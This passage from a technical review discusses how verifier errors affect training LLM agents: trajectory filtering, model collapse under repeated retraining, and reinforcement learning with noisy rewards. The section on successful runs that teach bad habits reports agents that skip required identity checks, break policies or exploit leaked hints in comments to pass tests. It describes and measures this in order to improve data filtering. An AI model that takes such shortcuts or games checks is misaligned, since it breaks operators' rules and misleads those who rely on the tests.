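| Pan and colleagues | Qwen3 models, command-line tasks | Runs that passed the tests | 3.3 points higher with an added LLM judge |
| Wu and colleagues, one project | Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56.0% (35,100 examples) | 56.4% (25,400) |
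| Wu and colleagues, two projects | Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53.2% (7,100) | 55.4% (3,500) |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | No overlap required | No significant difference (up to 7,400 examples) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15.7% (5,700) | 10.1% (2,300) |
| Pi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4% (264,207) | 5.06% (83,448) |

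### Lost examples

The simplest explanation for the bad results is that filtering leaves less data. Pi and colleagues discarded 68% of their trajectories, and Cheng and colleagues about 60%.

Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of removing failures from the effect of having less data by training on a mixture of successes and failures the same size as the set of successes. The 8B student scored 12.4% on this mixture, compared with 15.7% on the full dataset and 10.1% on successes alone. So 3.3 of the 5.6 points lost to filtering came from having fewer examples, and the other 2.3 came from having only successes. The 14B student lost the same number of points at each step. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so for each student these losses amount to three tasks and two tasks. The loss from having less data is therefore a little better established, but neither figure is precise.

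Data volume alone is a poor explanation of the NVIDIA result. Pi and colleagues used a model to build some synthetic tasks from a list of basic command-line skills and to adapt others from existing problems in subjects such as science and programming. Training on only the 139,841 trajectories from the skill-based tasks gave 12.4%, the same score as the full dataset, while training on only the 124,366 from adapted problems gave 6.18%. Removing the adapted-problem trajectories, nearly half the data, therefore did not lower the score. If the test filter removed mostly skill-based trajectories, that could have lowered the score whether or not the failed runs were useful in themselves.

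The effect of discarding a trajectory also depends on whether its environment is discarded too. Wu and colleagues started with 17,600 examples, which gave a score of 53.2%, and doubled the data in different ways. Adding new project folders, each with its own task, raised the score to 56.0%. Adding a second task in each existing folder raised it only to 53.8%, and adding a second solution to each existing task raised it only to 53.9%. New environments seem to help more than new tasks or solutions in existing ones. In Terminal-World and the single-project part of Terminal-Universe, each environment had one task and one trajectory, so every rejection removed an environment from the dataset.

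SKT avoids most of this loss by trying again after a rejection. This works only for developers who can run several attempts per task, since those with a fixed set of trajectories can only delete the rejected ones.

The doubling experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much filtering helped in Terminal-Universe. If doubling the number of project folders adds 2.8 points, losing 28% of them should lower the score by about 1.3 points. The filtered single-project dataset was 28% smaller, yet its score was 0.4 points higher. Removing the failures may therefore have raised the score by one to two points, with the loss of folders cancelling most of that gain. This estimate is uncertain because the noise between runs is as large as these differences.

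### Correct runs that the tests rejected

How well a filter for successful trajectories works depends on how it defines success. In Terminal-World, about 3,400 trajectories failed their tests. Cheng and colleagues gave 300 of these to four LLM judges, which classified about two thirds as having completed the task.

If the judges were right and the sample was typical, the tests rejected about 2,300 correct trajectories, as many as they accepted. Even if every accepted trajectory was correct, the true positive rate would be only about 50%. Most of the rejected trajectories would then be good examples, which could explain why removing them hurt.

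But LLM judges can be lenient, as they were when they re-graded mathematical solutions for Rao and colleagues, so two thirds is probably too high. Even if only one third of the rejected trajectories were correct, the filter would have discarded about 1,100 good examples.

The pipelines check their tests in a way that makes such mistakes likely. Terminal-World requires that the tests run without errors and that they fail before the agent acts. The second requirement catches a test that accepts everything. But a test that no solution could pass, such as one that looks for a file under the wrong name, meets both requirements. Pi and colleagues generated no reference solutions because they considered it too difficult to produce correct ones without human verification. They relied on tasks that are easy to check, and never confirmed that a correct solution could pass.

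SKT and Meta-Task, the two projects where verification clearly helped, both run a solution against the tests before accepting any task. The two projects where filtering by tests clearly hurt never ran a known solution against their tests. These projects differed in many other ways, and a solution that passes may itself be wrong. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if false negatives were a large part of the problem. As a simple precaution, a developer can read a few dozen of the trajectories marked as failed before deleting them, and count how many actually failed.

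### Useful steps in failed runs

Trajectories that really do fail may still be worth imitating in part. Suppose an agent has to repair a web server. It finds the log, identifies the faulty setting and corrects it, but doesn't restart the server. The test fails, but a student model that can't yet find the log would learn from almost every step.

Shen and colleagues suggest that verification may have made so little difference in their experiment because students first learn to find their way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, which correct and incorrect runs both teach. In another experiment, they removed the teacher's reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and left only the tool calls. The student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, which shows how much of the value lies in the process. They warn that correctness may become essential once a student has mastered these basic skills,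 which they couldn't test with the models and data they had.

Pi and colleagues also think that failed runs show the student realistic errors and how an agent recovers from them. Their base model solved only about two of 89 tasks, so even flawed demonstrations from a much stronger teacher would probably have improved it. A weak starting model can't fully explain the benefit, though, because SKT's student also started at only 5.8 points on one of its benchmarks, SkillsBench, and unverified data made it worse.

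Instead of deleting the failures, Cheng and colleagues also tried training the student to make them less likely, while it learned from the successes as usual. The 8B student scored 9.0% and the 14B student 14.6%, each one task below its score when the failures were deleted. Cheng and colleagues argue that penalizing a whole failed trajectory also discourages the correct steps within it. That is plausible, and the penalty would do more damage if many of the failures were really successes. But differences of one task are weak evidence that a penalty is worse than deletion.

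A developer can also keep a failure when the agent later fixes it. Wu and colleagues did this with long sessions in which a simulated user makes one request after another. Tests check the work after each round, and the simulated user describes any failure as an ordinary complaint, without revealing the tests. The pipeline removes failed rounds from the end of a session but keeps earlier ones that led to a successful repair. Of the 3,079 sessions in the dataset, 69.6% contain such a repair.

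Wu and colleagues measured the effect on EvoCode-Bench v2, which scores how far an agent gets through a series of coding requests before its first failure. Adding the sessions to the single-project data raised the score from 18.4 to 21.0. When the sessions were generated without round-by-round checks, the score barely improved, reaching 18.8. The simulated user's complaints were also based on the checks, so the difference reflects both better conversations and better selection. In this design, a failed test leads to a repair that the student can learn from, whereas a filter on whole trajectories would discard the session.

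If mistakes are left in the trajectories, the student may learn to make them. GLM-5's developers avoid this by training only on the recovery. The Terminal-Bench experiments with failed trajectories used complete runs for training, so they don't show whether training only on the recovery would have worked better than keeping the failed runs whole or discarding them.

### Broken tasks

Tan and colleagues switched off the checks on both tasks and trajectories, while the other experiments kept the tasks fixed and filtered only the attempts. A task with a missing file or a wrong evaluator can spoil every example made from it, whereas a bad trajectory spoils only one. The gap of 11.91 to 24.61 points therefore measures the value of the whole pipeline rather than the benefit of discarding failed runs alone.

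Terminal-Universe provides some evidence on tasks alone. When its pipeline rebuilds a project folder from a recorded run, it can recover only the files that run's agent opened or changed. An agent then adds missing files and dependencies without solving the task. Among folders from command-line work, this raised the share with enough material to attempt the task from 40.2% to 93.5%, according to an LLM judge.

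Wu and colleagues trained one student on 35,800 attempts in the incomplete folders and another on the same number in the completed ones, using the same requests and the same teacher. They didn't filter either set with tests. The first student scored 48.7% and the second 52.9%. Repairing the environments therefore raised the score by 4.2 points, more than filtering trajectories did on either type of task. In the incomplete folders, the teacher often spent part of its run recreating missing files before it could start on the request, so the student learned partly from file recreation instead of the requested work.

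Even when trained on the incomplete folders, the student scored 2.5 points higher than the original model, so broken tasks alone don't explain why SKT's unverified data did harm.

The ability that SKT teaches may explain more. When Tan and colleagues tested their verified student without the skill files, it beat the original model by only 0.53 to 5.69 points, compared with 8.68 to 18.91 with them. Most of what it had learned was how to use written instructions. Without the checks, a task may not need its skill, and the teacher may open the skill and then ignore it. A student trained on many such runs could learn to ignore skills too. Tan and colleagues didn't test the task checks and the trajectory checks separately, so this remains a guess.

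The teacher's ability also matters. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B directly on 35,800 of the recorded runs they had used to rebuild the folders, and its average score across two harnesses fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, attempted the recovered tasks in the completed folders, and training on its runs instead raised the average to 52.1%. They didn't use tests to filter either set of runs. Unverified data can therefore help or do serious damage, depending on which model produced it and whether the task made sense, and the risk is greater when the student is already better than the agents it imitates.

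### Successful runs that teach bad habits

All filters based on final results can accept runs that broke a rule along the way. Suppose a company requires its customer service agent to confirm a caller's identity before changing a booking. One agent asks for the booking reference and the caller's date of birth, and another changes the booking straight away. The database ends up the same, so a check of the final records accepts both runs. SFT on the second run would then teach the student to skip the identity check.

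*Policy-Verified Self-Training* found that 71 of the 570 successful trajectories in one set, about one in eight, had broken a policy. A filter on success would have put them into the training data. An agent that breaks a rule may even be more likely to succeed, since it can take shortcuts that an obedient agent can't. Filtering for success could then raise the share of violations in the dataset.

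In *RSI-Dojo*, selecting trajectories by outcome alone gave a score of 26.13, selecting by behaviour alone gave 30.66, and selecting by both gave 53.29. Combining the filters would have made little difference if they had removed mostly the same trajectories, so the large gain suggests that many successful runs involved bad behaviour and many well-behaved runs failed.

This also helps explain why Meta-Task's extra judge improved a dataset where every run had already passed. A comment left in a file might tell the agent which line to change. An agent that follows it passes the tests, but a student trained on that run learns to look for hints that a real project won't contain. Pan and colleagues had the judge read whole trajectories because they found that a model often misjudged a task when it saw only the task's files. Reading the trajectories also let them remove only the runs in which the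 agent had benefited from the leak and keep those in which it had solved the problem properly.

Some rules of conduct are simple enough to check with code. In Terminal-Universe's two-project tasks, the agent may read the reference project but must not change it, and the tests check that its files are unchanged at the end. A program can also confirm from the log that an identity check came before a booking change. It is harder to write code that checks whether the agent asked a sensible question or understood the answer.

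## What happens when models are retrained on verified data again and again?

A student model trained on filtered trajectories can generate the next dataset, as in STaR (Zelikman et al.). Errors the verifier missed in the first round then affect the examples in the second. Whether these errors grow or die out over many rounds depends on what enters the loop besides the model's own output.

### Collapse without a verifier

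Model collapse sets in gradually when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish early collapse, in which the model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

Sampling alone can cause it. Suppose one in 1,000 customer messages is in Welsh, and a model that has learned this share exactly generates 1,000 new messages. There is a 37% chance that none is in Welsh, which would leave the next model with no Welsh to learn from. If two are in Welsh, the next model overestimates the share, but Welsh can still disappear in a later round. A lost category never comes back, so after enough rounds only one kind of message is left. Limits of the model and of the training procedure add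 more errors.

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated retraining on OPT-125m, a small language model. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then fine-tuned each new generation on text generated by the previous one, and performance got worse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each round, the model got only slightly worse, but those runs also trained for twice as long, so the original text may not explain the whole difference. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and so probably removes rare text faster than random sampling would.

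### Keeping real data in the mix

In that experiment, new data replaced most or all of the old, but developers more often add new data to what they have. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The original stories, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, stood in for real data. Test error rose when each round's new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data. A purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the benefit of adding.

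In linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, each round of retraining adds the same amount of sampling noise. If new data replaces old, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the dataset, so its noise adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the error stays bounded. It doesn't return to its starting value, though, and an image model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on accumulated data still stopped generating details such as glasses.

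*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that, without a verifier or new real data, larger synthetic samples can bring a statistical model's error arbitrarily close to the first model's error but never below it.

New real data can lower the error further. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a case like web scraping, where each new batch mixes real and synthetic examples and nobody knows which are which. They prove that a model estimating a bell curve converges to the truth if any fixed share of each batch is real, even 1%, but convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic. At 90% synthetic, their update rule implies that the total number of rounds must grow about 32-fold to halve the squared error of the estimated average, compared with twofold for real data alone.

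### How a verifier brings in outside information

Even when a pipeline that filters its own output adds no new real data, the verifier can still supply information. A test suite or a stored answer contains facts about the task that the model may lack, and each verdict conveys a little of that information.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this for linear regression. The true relationship is y = xᵀθ* + noise, where x holds the inputs and θ* the true weights. A first model estimates the weights from a limited set of real examples and then generates new values of y. The verifier accepts an example if

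|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here θ_c is the centre of the verifier's plausible range, r is its tolerance, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The analysis assumes that the true weights lie within r of the centre, that the verifier never changes, and that each new model trains only on the latest accepted batch.

After one round, the new model's squared error has three parts. The first is noise from the finite synthetic batch, which shrinks as the batch grows. The second is what remains of the first model's random error after filtering, which is always less than the original. The third is new error from the pull towards the verifier's centre. Retraining helps when filtering removes more error than this pull adds, so the same imperfect verifier can improve a weak model but harm a good one.

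Over many rounds, the filter pulls the model towards θ_c. If the accepted batches keep growing, the model converges to θ_c rather than the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point. Even an unbiased verifier with unlimited synthetic data needs more than one round to remove the original error.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose parcels take 10 days to arrive on average, with a standard deviation of 2 days. A model trained on a few real records estimates the average at 9 days. It generates a very large batch of delivery times around 9 days, and a verifier accepts those between 8 and 13 days. The next model's estimate is the average of the accepted values.

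For a current estimate m, set α = (8 − m)/2 and β = (13 − m)/2. The average of the accepted values is

m + 2 × (φ(α) − φ(β)) / (Φ(β) − Φ(α))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the share of it below a given point. With m = 9, α is −0.5 and β is 2, so the new estimate is 9 + 2 × (0.352 − 0.054) / 0.669 = 9.89. Later rounds repeat the calculation.

| Retraining rounds | Estimated average | Error | Share of this model's output that passes |
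|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | −1.00 | 66.9% |
| 1 | 9.89 | −0.11 | 76.8% |
| 2 | 10.25 | +0.25 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 10.39 | +0.39 | 78.8% |
| Limit | 10.50 | +0.50 | 78.9% |

One round of retraining removes nearly all of the error. Later rounds move the estimate past the true value, and it settles at 10.5, the midpoint of the accepted range. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that would see steady progress while the model moved away from the truth. If the first estimate had been 9.7, many rounds would have left the model less accurate than no retraining.

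A one-sided check is riskier. If the verifier rejected times under 8 days but had no upper limit, the estimate would rise without bound, although more slowly as fewer examples failed. A judge that penalises short answers but never long ones could similarly make answers longer and longer.

The example also leaves out a loss of variety. The values accepted in the first round have a standard deviation of only about 1.2 days, but in Yi and colleagues' theory every model generates with the original spread, here 2 days. A model that also learned the spread from its training data would lose almost 40% of it in the first round and more in each later round.

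### The same pattern in trained models

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. Their verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and they kept the 10% of generated images it rated most realistic. After 40 rounds of retraining, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image realism, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. Without the filter, the images degenerated badly.

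The strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 real images, so the loop passed on information from real data that the generator was never trained on. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator was initially trained on all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented collapse.

A second measure, how well the model accounted for real test images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, as the theory predicts. Realism kept improving during the decline. The verifier had selected for realism, but the second measure also depends on variety.

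Their language experiment is less informative. SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, wrote summaries of news articles, and the filter kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human summaries. Over 15 rounds the model's score rose and then levelled off, while an unfiltered model stayed near its starting score. But the researchers used the same word-overlap measure to filter the summaries and to test the model, so a drift towards wording that scores well on that measure would have looked like progress.

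### How strict should the verifier be in theory?

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, remove the verifier's bias and ask how strict it should be. A model with d weights learns from n real examples, which leaves it with a typical error of about √(d/n). It then generates m answers with added random noise of size σ, which plays the role of sampling temperature in a language model. The verifier knows the right value and accepts an answer within a threshold δ of it. The number accepted is on the order of

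m × min(1, δ / √(σ² + d/n))

In their simulations d is 20 and n is 2,000, so the typical error is 0.1. If the noise is 0.5, a threshold of 0.1 accepts about 16% of the answers and a threshold of 0.05 accepts about 8%. Halving the threshold therefore leaves half as many examples, but the squared error of each accepted answer falls to a quarter, so the noise in the retrained model still halves. The error inherited from the first model is proportional to (δ/σ)⁴, so it falls 16-fold. The stricter threshold is better as long as enough examples remain.

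That holds when retraining updates every weight. Developers often update only some weights to save memory, and then tighter verification can make the model worse. The frozen weights keep their old errors, which act as noise that no threshold removes, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer examples to average this noise out. Error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. If half of the 20 weights are frozen, the best threshold for this noise is around 0.07, up to a constant factor.

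Surprisingly, adding some random noise to the answers helps. Without noise, the model generates what it already predicts, and the verifier keeps only the questions the model already answers well, so retraining on them teaches it almost nothing. With some noise, an answer can pass because the noise happened to cancel the model's error, and such an answer contains a correction. Too much noise makes the retrained model less precise, so a moderate amount works best.

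How much a strict threshold helps also depends on whether all of the model's weights are updated. With noise of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, the leading terms of Sheen and Zhou's formula give a remaining error of about 0.2% of the inherited error when all weights are updated. When half the weights are frozen, about 44% of the error in the updated weights remains, however strict the verifier is.

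They also tested a model that predicts how similar people will find two sentences, with human ratings as the verifier. An intermediate threshold was best even when they updated all 762 weights. Noise in the ratings may be one reason, and the strictest thresholds may also have left too few examples to fit so many weights. Gureja and colleagues' student models also did best with a test threshold below the maximum, though faulty tests were probably part of the cause.

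Repeated rounds work well in this theory because the verifier is unbiased. If the threshold δ is small compared with the noise σ and all weights are updated, each round multiplies what is left of the original squared error by at most 2/9 × (δ/σ)⁴. Some sampling error always remains. With a threshold ten times the noise, removing a fixed proportion of the original error takes on the order of 100 rounds.

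### Fixed and moving references

Both theories keep the verifier fixed. Li and colleagues argue that this is essential, and use information theory to explain why. Let X be whatever makes answers right or wrong, Z_t the model after t rounds, and S the outside signal. The mutual information I(X; Z_t) measures how much the model's state reveals about X. Then

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

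The last term is the information about the task that the signal adds to what the model already contains. In closed-loop self-training this term is zero, so the model can at best keep the information it has. The term also reaches zero once a model has learned all it can from a verifier, so even a good verifier eventually stops helping.

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of signal that keep the loop open. Hard verifiers, such as proof checkers and test suites, apply a definite rule that doesn't depend on the model's current state. Soft but fixed references, such as a teacher model, a written rubric or a frozen judge, have no definite rule for correctness but can still work if they don't change along with the student.

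In one of their own experiments, they trained a judge to work out from a conversation what the user wanted and to decide whether the response complied. They trained each new version on the previous version's verdicts, with no outside standard. The judge accepted fewer of the same responses in every round until it rejected nearly all of them, but its individual criticisms still sounded plausible.

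A fixed reference can still be wrong, however. Another of their judges was trained on correct solutions from one family of models and wrong solutions from another, and it learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Freezing that judge would have stopped it from drifting, but Yi and colleagues' result suggests that a model retrained on its verdicts would drift towards the style it favoured.

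Some pipelines fall between the two cases. DeepSeek-V4 judged its own answers during training using fixed written rubrics, but its interpretation of them could change.

The inequality limits how much information a model can have about the task, which is different from how well it performs. Sheen and Zhou cite work showing that training on a model's own predictions can improve performance under suitable conditions. A model trained in a closed loop therefore doesn't have to get worse on every measure, at least at first.

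### Which assumptions hold for language models?

The assumptions that a verifier accepts or rejects each example and stays fixed between rounds fit rejection sampling well when it uses test suites or proof checkers, which normally don't change. Reinforcement learning also gives negative weight to failures, which neither regression theory covers. Sheen and Zhou found that a filter can favour questions the model already answers well. Strict tests have a similar effect, since they tend to remove hard problems.

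The assumption that each model trains only on the latest batch often fails. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline that also starts from the same base model each time. It trains on all the verified data so far and has a strong labeler answer the new questions. Keeping old data should slow any drift, but if the same biased verifier approved most of it, the bias remains.

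Other assumptions have no obvious equivalent. In regression, an error is a distance that random noise can cancel. A program that ignores leap years has no such distance from a correct one, and raising the sampling temperature may produce a different bug instead of a fix. Yi and colleagues concede that language may have no single true model to converge to, so it is unclear what the "centre" of a test suite would be, but a bug that no test covers can survive every round.

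The long-run prediction is the least tested. None of these works followed a language model through many rounds of retraining with a verifier of known bias and measured the result independently. Li and colleagues list the effect of verifier errors over repeated training as an open question. Until there is better evidence, a developer can test each new model on human-checked tasks that the verifier never grades, and stop retraining when the score on those tasks falls, even if the verifier's pass rate is still rising.

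## How much verifier error can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Rejection sampling produces a dataset that people can inspect before training, whereas in reinforcement learning the model makes new attempts at every step and each mistaken verdict directly affects the next update. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. In 2026, one group concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and another that noisy data is destructive. Whether the verifier errs at random or makes the same mistakes every time explains much of the disagreement.

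### One training step

Nearly all the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training scheme behind DeepSeek-R1. As in the earlier example with 16 attempts at one repair, the verifier gives each attempt in a group a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage. It then works out which change to the model's parameters would make each attempt more likely, multiplies that change by the attempt's advantage, and averages the results over the group. Finally, it moves the parameters a small step in the direction of that average.

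The advantages in a group add up to zero, so learning depends on how far apart they put correct and wrong attempts.

### The gap between correct and wrong attempts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate this gap for a verifier that makes random errors. A correct attempt passes with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, and nothing else about the attempt matters. If p is the share of wrong attempts, the mean reward is

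q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A correct attempt earns TPR on average, which makes its average advantage (TPR − q)/σ. For a wrong attempt it is (FPR − q)/σ. Subtract one from the other, and q cancels in the numerator:

gap = (TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

Here J is Youden's index. The formula assumes a large group, because the mean and standard deviation of a small group vary by chance.

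The verifier in the 1,000-attempt example has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, so J is 0.7. On problems where 70% of attempts are wrong, the reward has a mean of 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 and a standard deviation σ of about 0.49. Correct attempts get an average advantage of about +1.00 and wrong ones about −0.43, a gap of about 1.42. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.18, so this one separates correct from wrong attempts about two thirds as strongly.

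A verifier's value as a filter can differ a lot from its value as a reward. On the same problems, filtering with the stricter verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote for Yin and colleagues would produce a dataset that is 84% correct instead of 66%. But their J is only 0.62, and the gap is 1.45, almost the same as before.

### Slower learning or reversed learning

Rad and colleagues then follow the share of wrong attempts through training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct attempt and one kind of wrong attempt, it changes at the rate

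dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong attempts die out, however slowly. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong attempts take over. Noise therefore changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as J stays above zero. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

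False negatives especially slow the last part of training. If the verifier never rejects correct work, then once nearly all attempts are correct, nearly all rewards are 1 and their standard deviation σ shrinks towards zero. Dividing by σ then magnifies the penalty on the rare wrong attempt, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the verifier keeps rejecting some correct attempts, σ stays large and the error falls only as 1/t. Cutting a small remaining error to a hundredth of its size therefore takes about ten times as many total training steps in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second.

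To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems before training. Each figure below averages five runs of 1,410 steps.

| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
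| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of J, as predicted. Training with a verifier that had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 produced a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 8 points for a perfect verifier. The runs were too short to show whether the imperfect verifier would have caught up with more training.

Two of the verifiers have a J of 0.3, and the strict one did better than the lenient one, as the formula predicts. When the model solves only 12.8% of problems, the strict verifier accepts few attempts, so σ is small and the gap is 1.56, compared with 0.68 for the lenient verifier. With eight attempts per group, the strict verifier would often accept none, which probably explains why its actual lead was smaller than predicted. For a weak model on hard problems, false positives therefore do more harm than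 false negatives.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes cases where random noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training. Many developers penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J puts that balance at a lower accuracy, so longer training doesn't close the gap. Some models are also much more fragile than the theory predicts. In one study the survey cites, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4.

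### Small losses from random errors

The more optimistic side of the dispute also relies on experiments with random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with three unit tests per problem and groups of 16 attempts at each problem. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse every test result in the group, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. They scored the model by the average share of tests it passed on 90 other problems, with a deduction for answers in the wrong format. Training with correct test results raised this score from 48.7% to 89.0%.

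With 5% to 20% noise, the final score was within one point of the score without noise. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% noise and 2.0 points lower at 30%. Each figure comes from only three to six runs, and the true drop at 20% noise could be nearly three points. Other papers cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% noise, but the current version doesn't claim a general threshold.

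Losses rose steeply after that. The best score in each run was 8 points lower with 40% noise and 30 points lower with 50%. At 50%, J is zero, yet the model still ended above its starting score. One reason is that the noise didn't change the deduction for badly formatted answers, so the model could still learn the format.

The effect of noise also depended on what it reversed. At 10% noise, reversing whole groups lowered the best score by about one point, while reversing single attempts lowered it by 3.6 points and reversing single test results by 4.6. A group of 16 correct attempts shows how this can happen. If the verifier wrongly rejects them all, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If it rejects just one, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, and training pushes hard against correct work. This would happen more often as the model improves. The figures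 for single attempts and single test results come from two runs each, so their exact size is uncertain.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with LLM judges, which read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges recognised more than 90% of real passes, but the smaller judge was less often right when it predicted a pass. Its rewards kept rising after the model's true score had started to fall. With one run per judge, this is weak evidence about the cause, but it does show that whether an imperfect verifier is good enough depends on which verifier is used.

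A small experiment on graduate-level science questions found no loss in performance at 5% or 30% noise. However, each condition was run only once, and even training without noise added only six points.

### Larger losses from wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a different problem, in which the verifier compares attempts with a stored answer that is wrong. Earlier research had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised the right value because it was written in a different form.

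Zhu and Kang therefore re-verified the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, and a checking program and an LLM judge removed every supposedly wrong answer that matched a valid one. Zhu and Kang then inspected random samples of 100 and added any errors they found to the judge's instructions, until a new sample contained none. In all, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong.

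Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these than after training on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on AIME and AMC competition problems, respectively. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Changing the algorithm didn't help. With half the answers wrong, five methods intended to make training more stable or less biased did about as well as ordinary GRPO, but scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. One of the five corrects the update for the verifier's error rate, and it brought no clear improvement even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate.

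Human mistakes had similar effects. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of the 600 examples they checked. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

These results and an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe both cast doubt on the earlier claims of robustness. In the experiment, purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the benchmark before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems. Zhu and Kang used the same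 model but also tested it on competitions held after its release.

### Why random errors average out

The papers on the two sides agree more closely about low error rates than their titles suggest. With 10% of the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, which is within the uncertainty of the results for random noise. The difference is in what happens when the same problem comes up again.

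In the MBPP experiment, each problem came up in roughly 33 groups. With 20% noise, chance reversed the verdicts in about 7 of the groups, but the other 26 outweighed them. On average, 60% of the clean signal remained, which equals J (a TPR of 0.8 minus an FPR of 0.2). A verifier that is always wrong about one problem in five and always right about the rest has the same error rate, but on the problems it gets wrong, all 33 groups push the model in the wrong direction.

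Not every persistent error pushes the wrong way, though. This becomes clear if one works out J separately for each problem.

| Fault in the check | TPR on that problem | FPR on that problem | J on that problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored answer is wrong | 0 | Share of wrong attempts that repeat it | Zero or negative |
| The tests miss a bug | 1 | Share of wrong attempts that pass | Zero or positive |
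| No attempt can pass | 0 | 0 | Zero |

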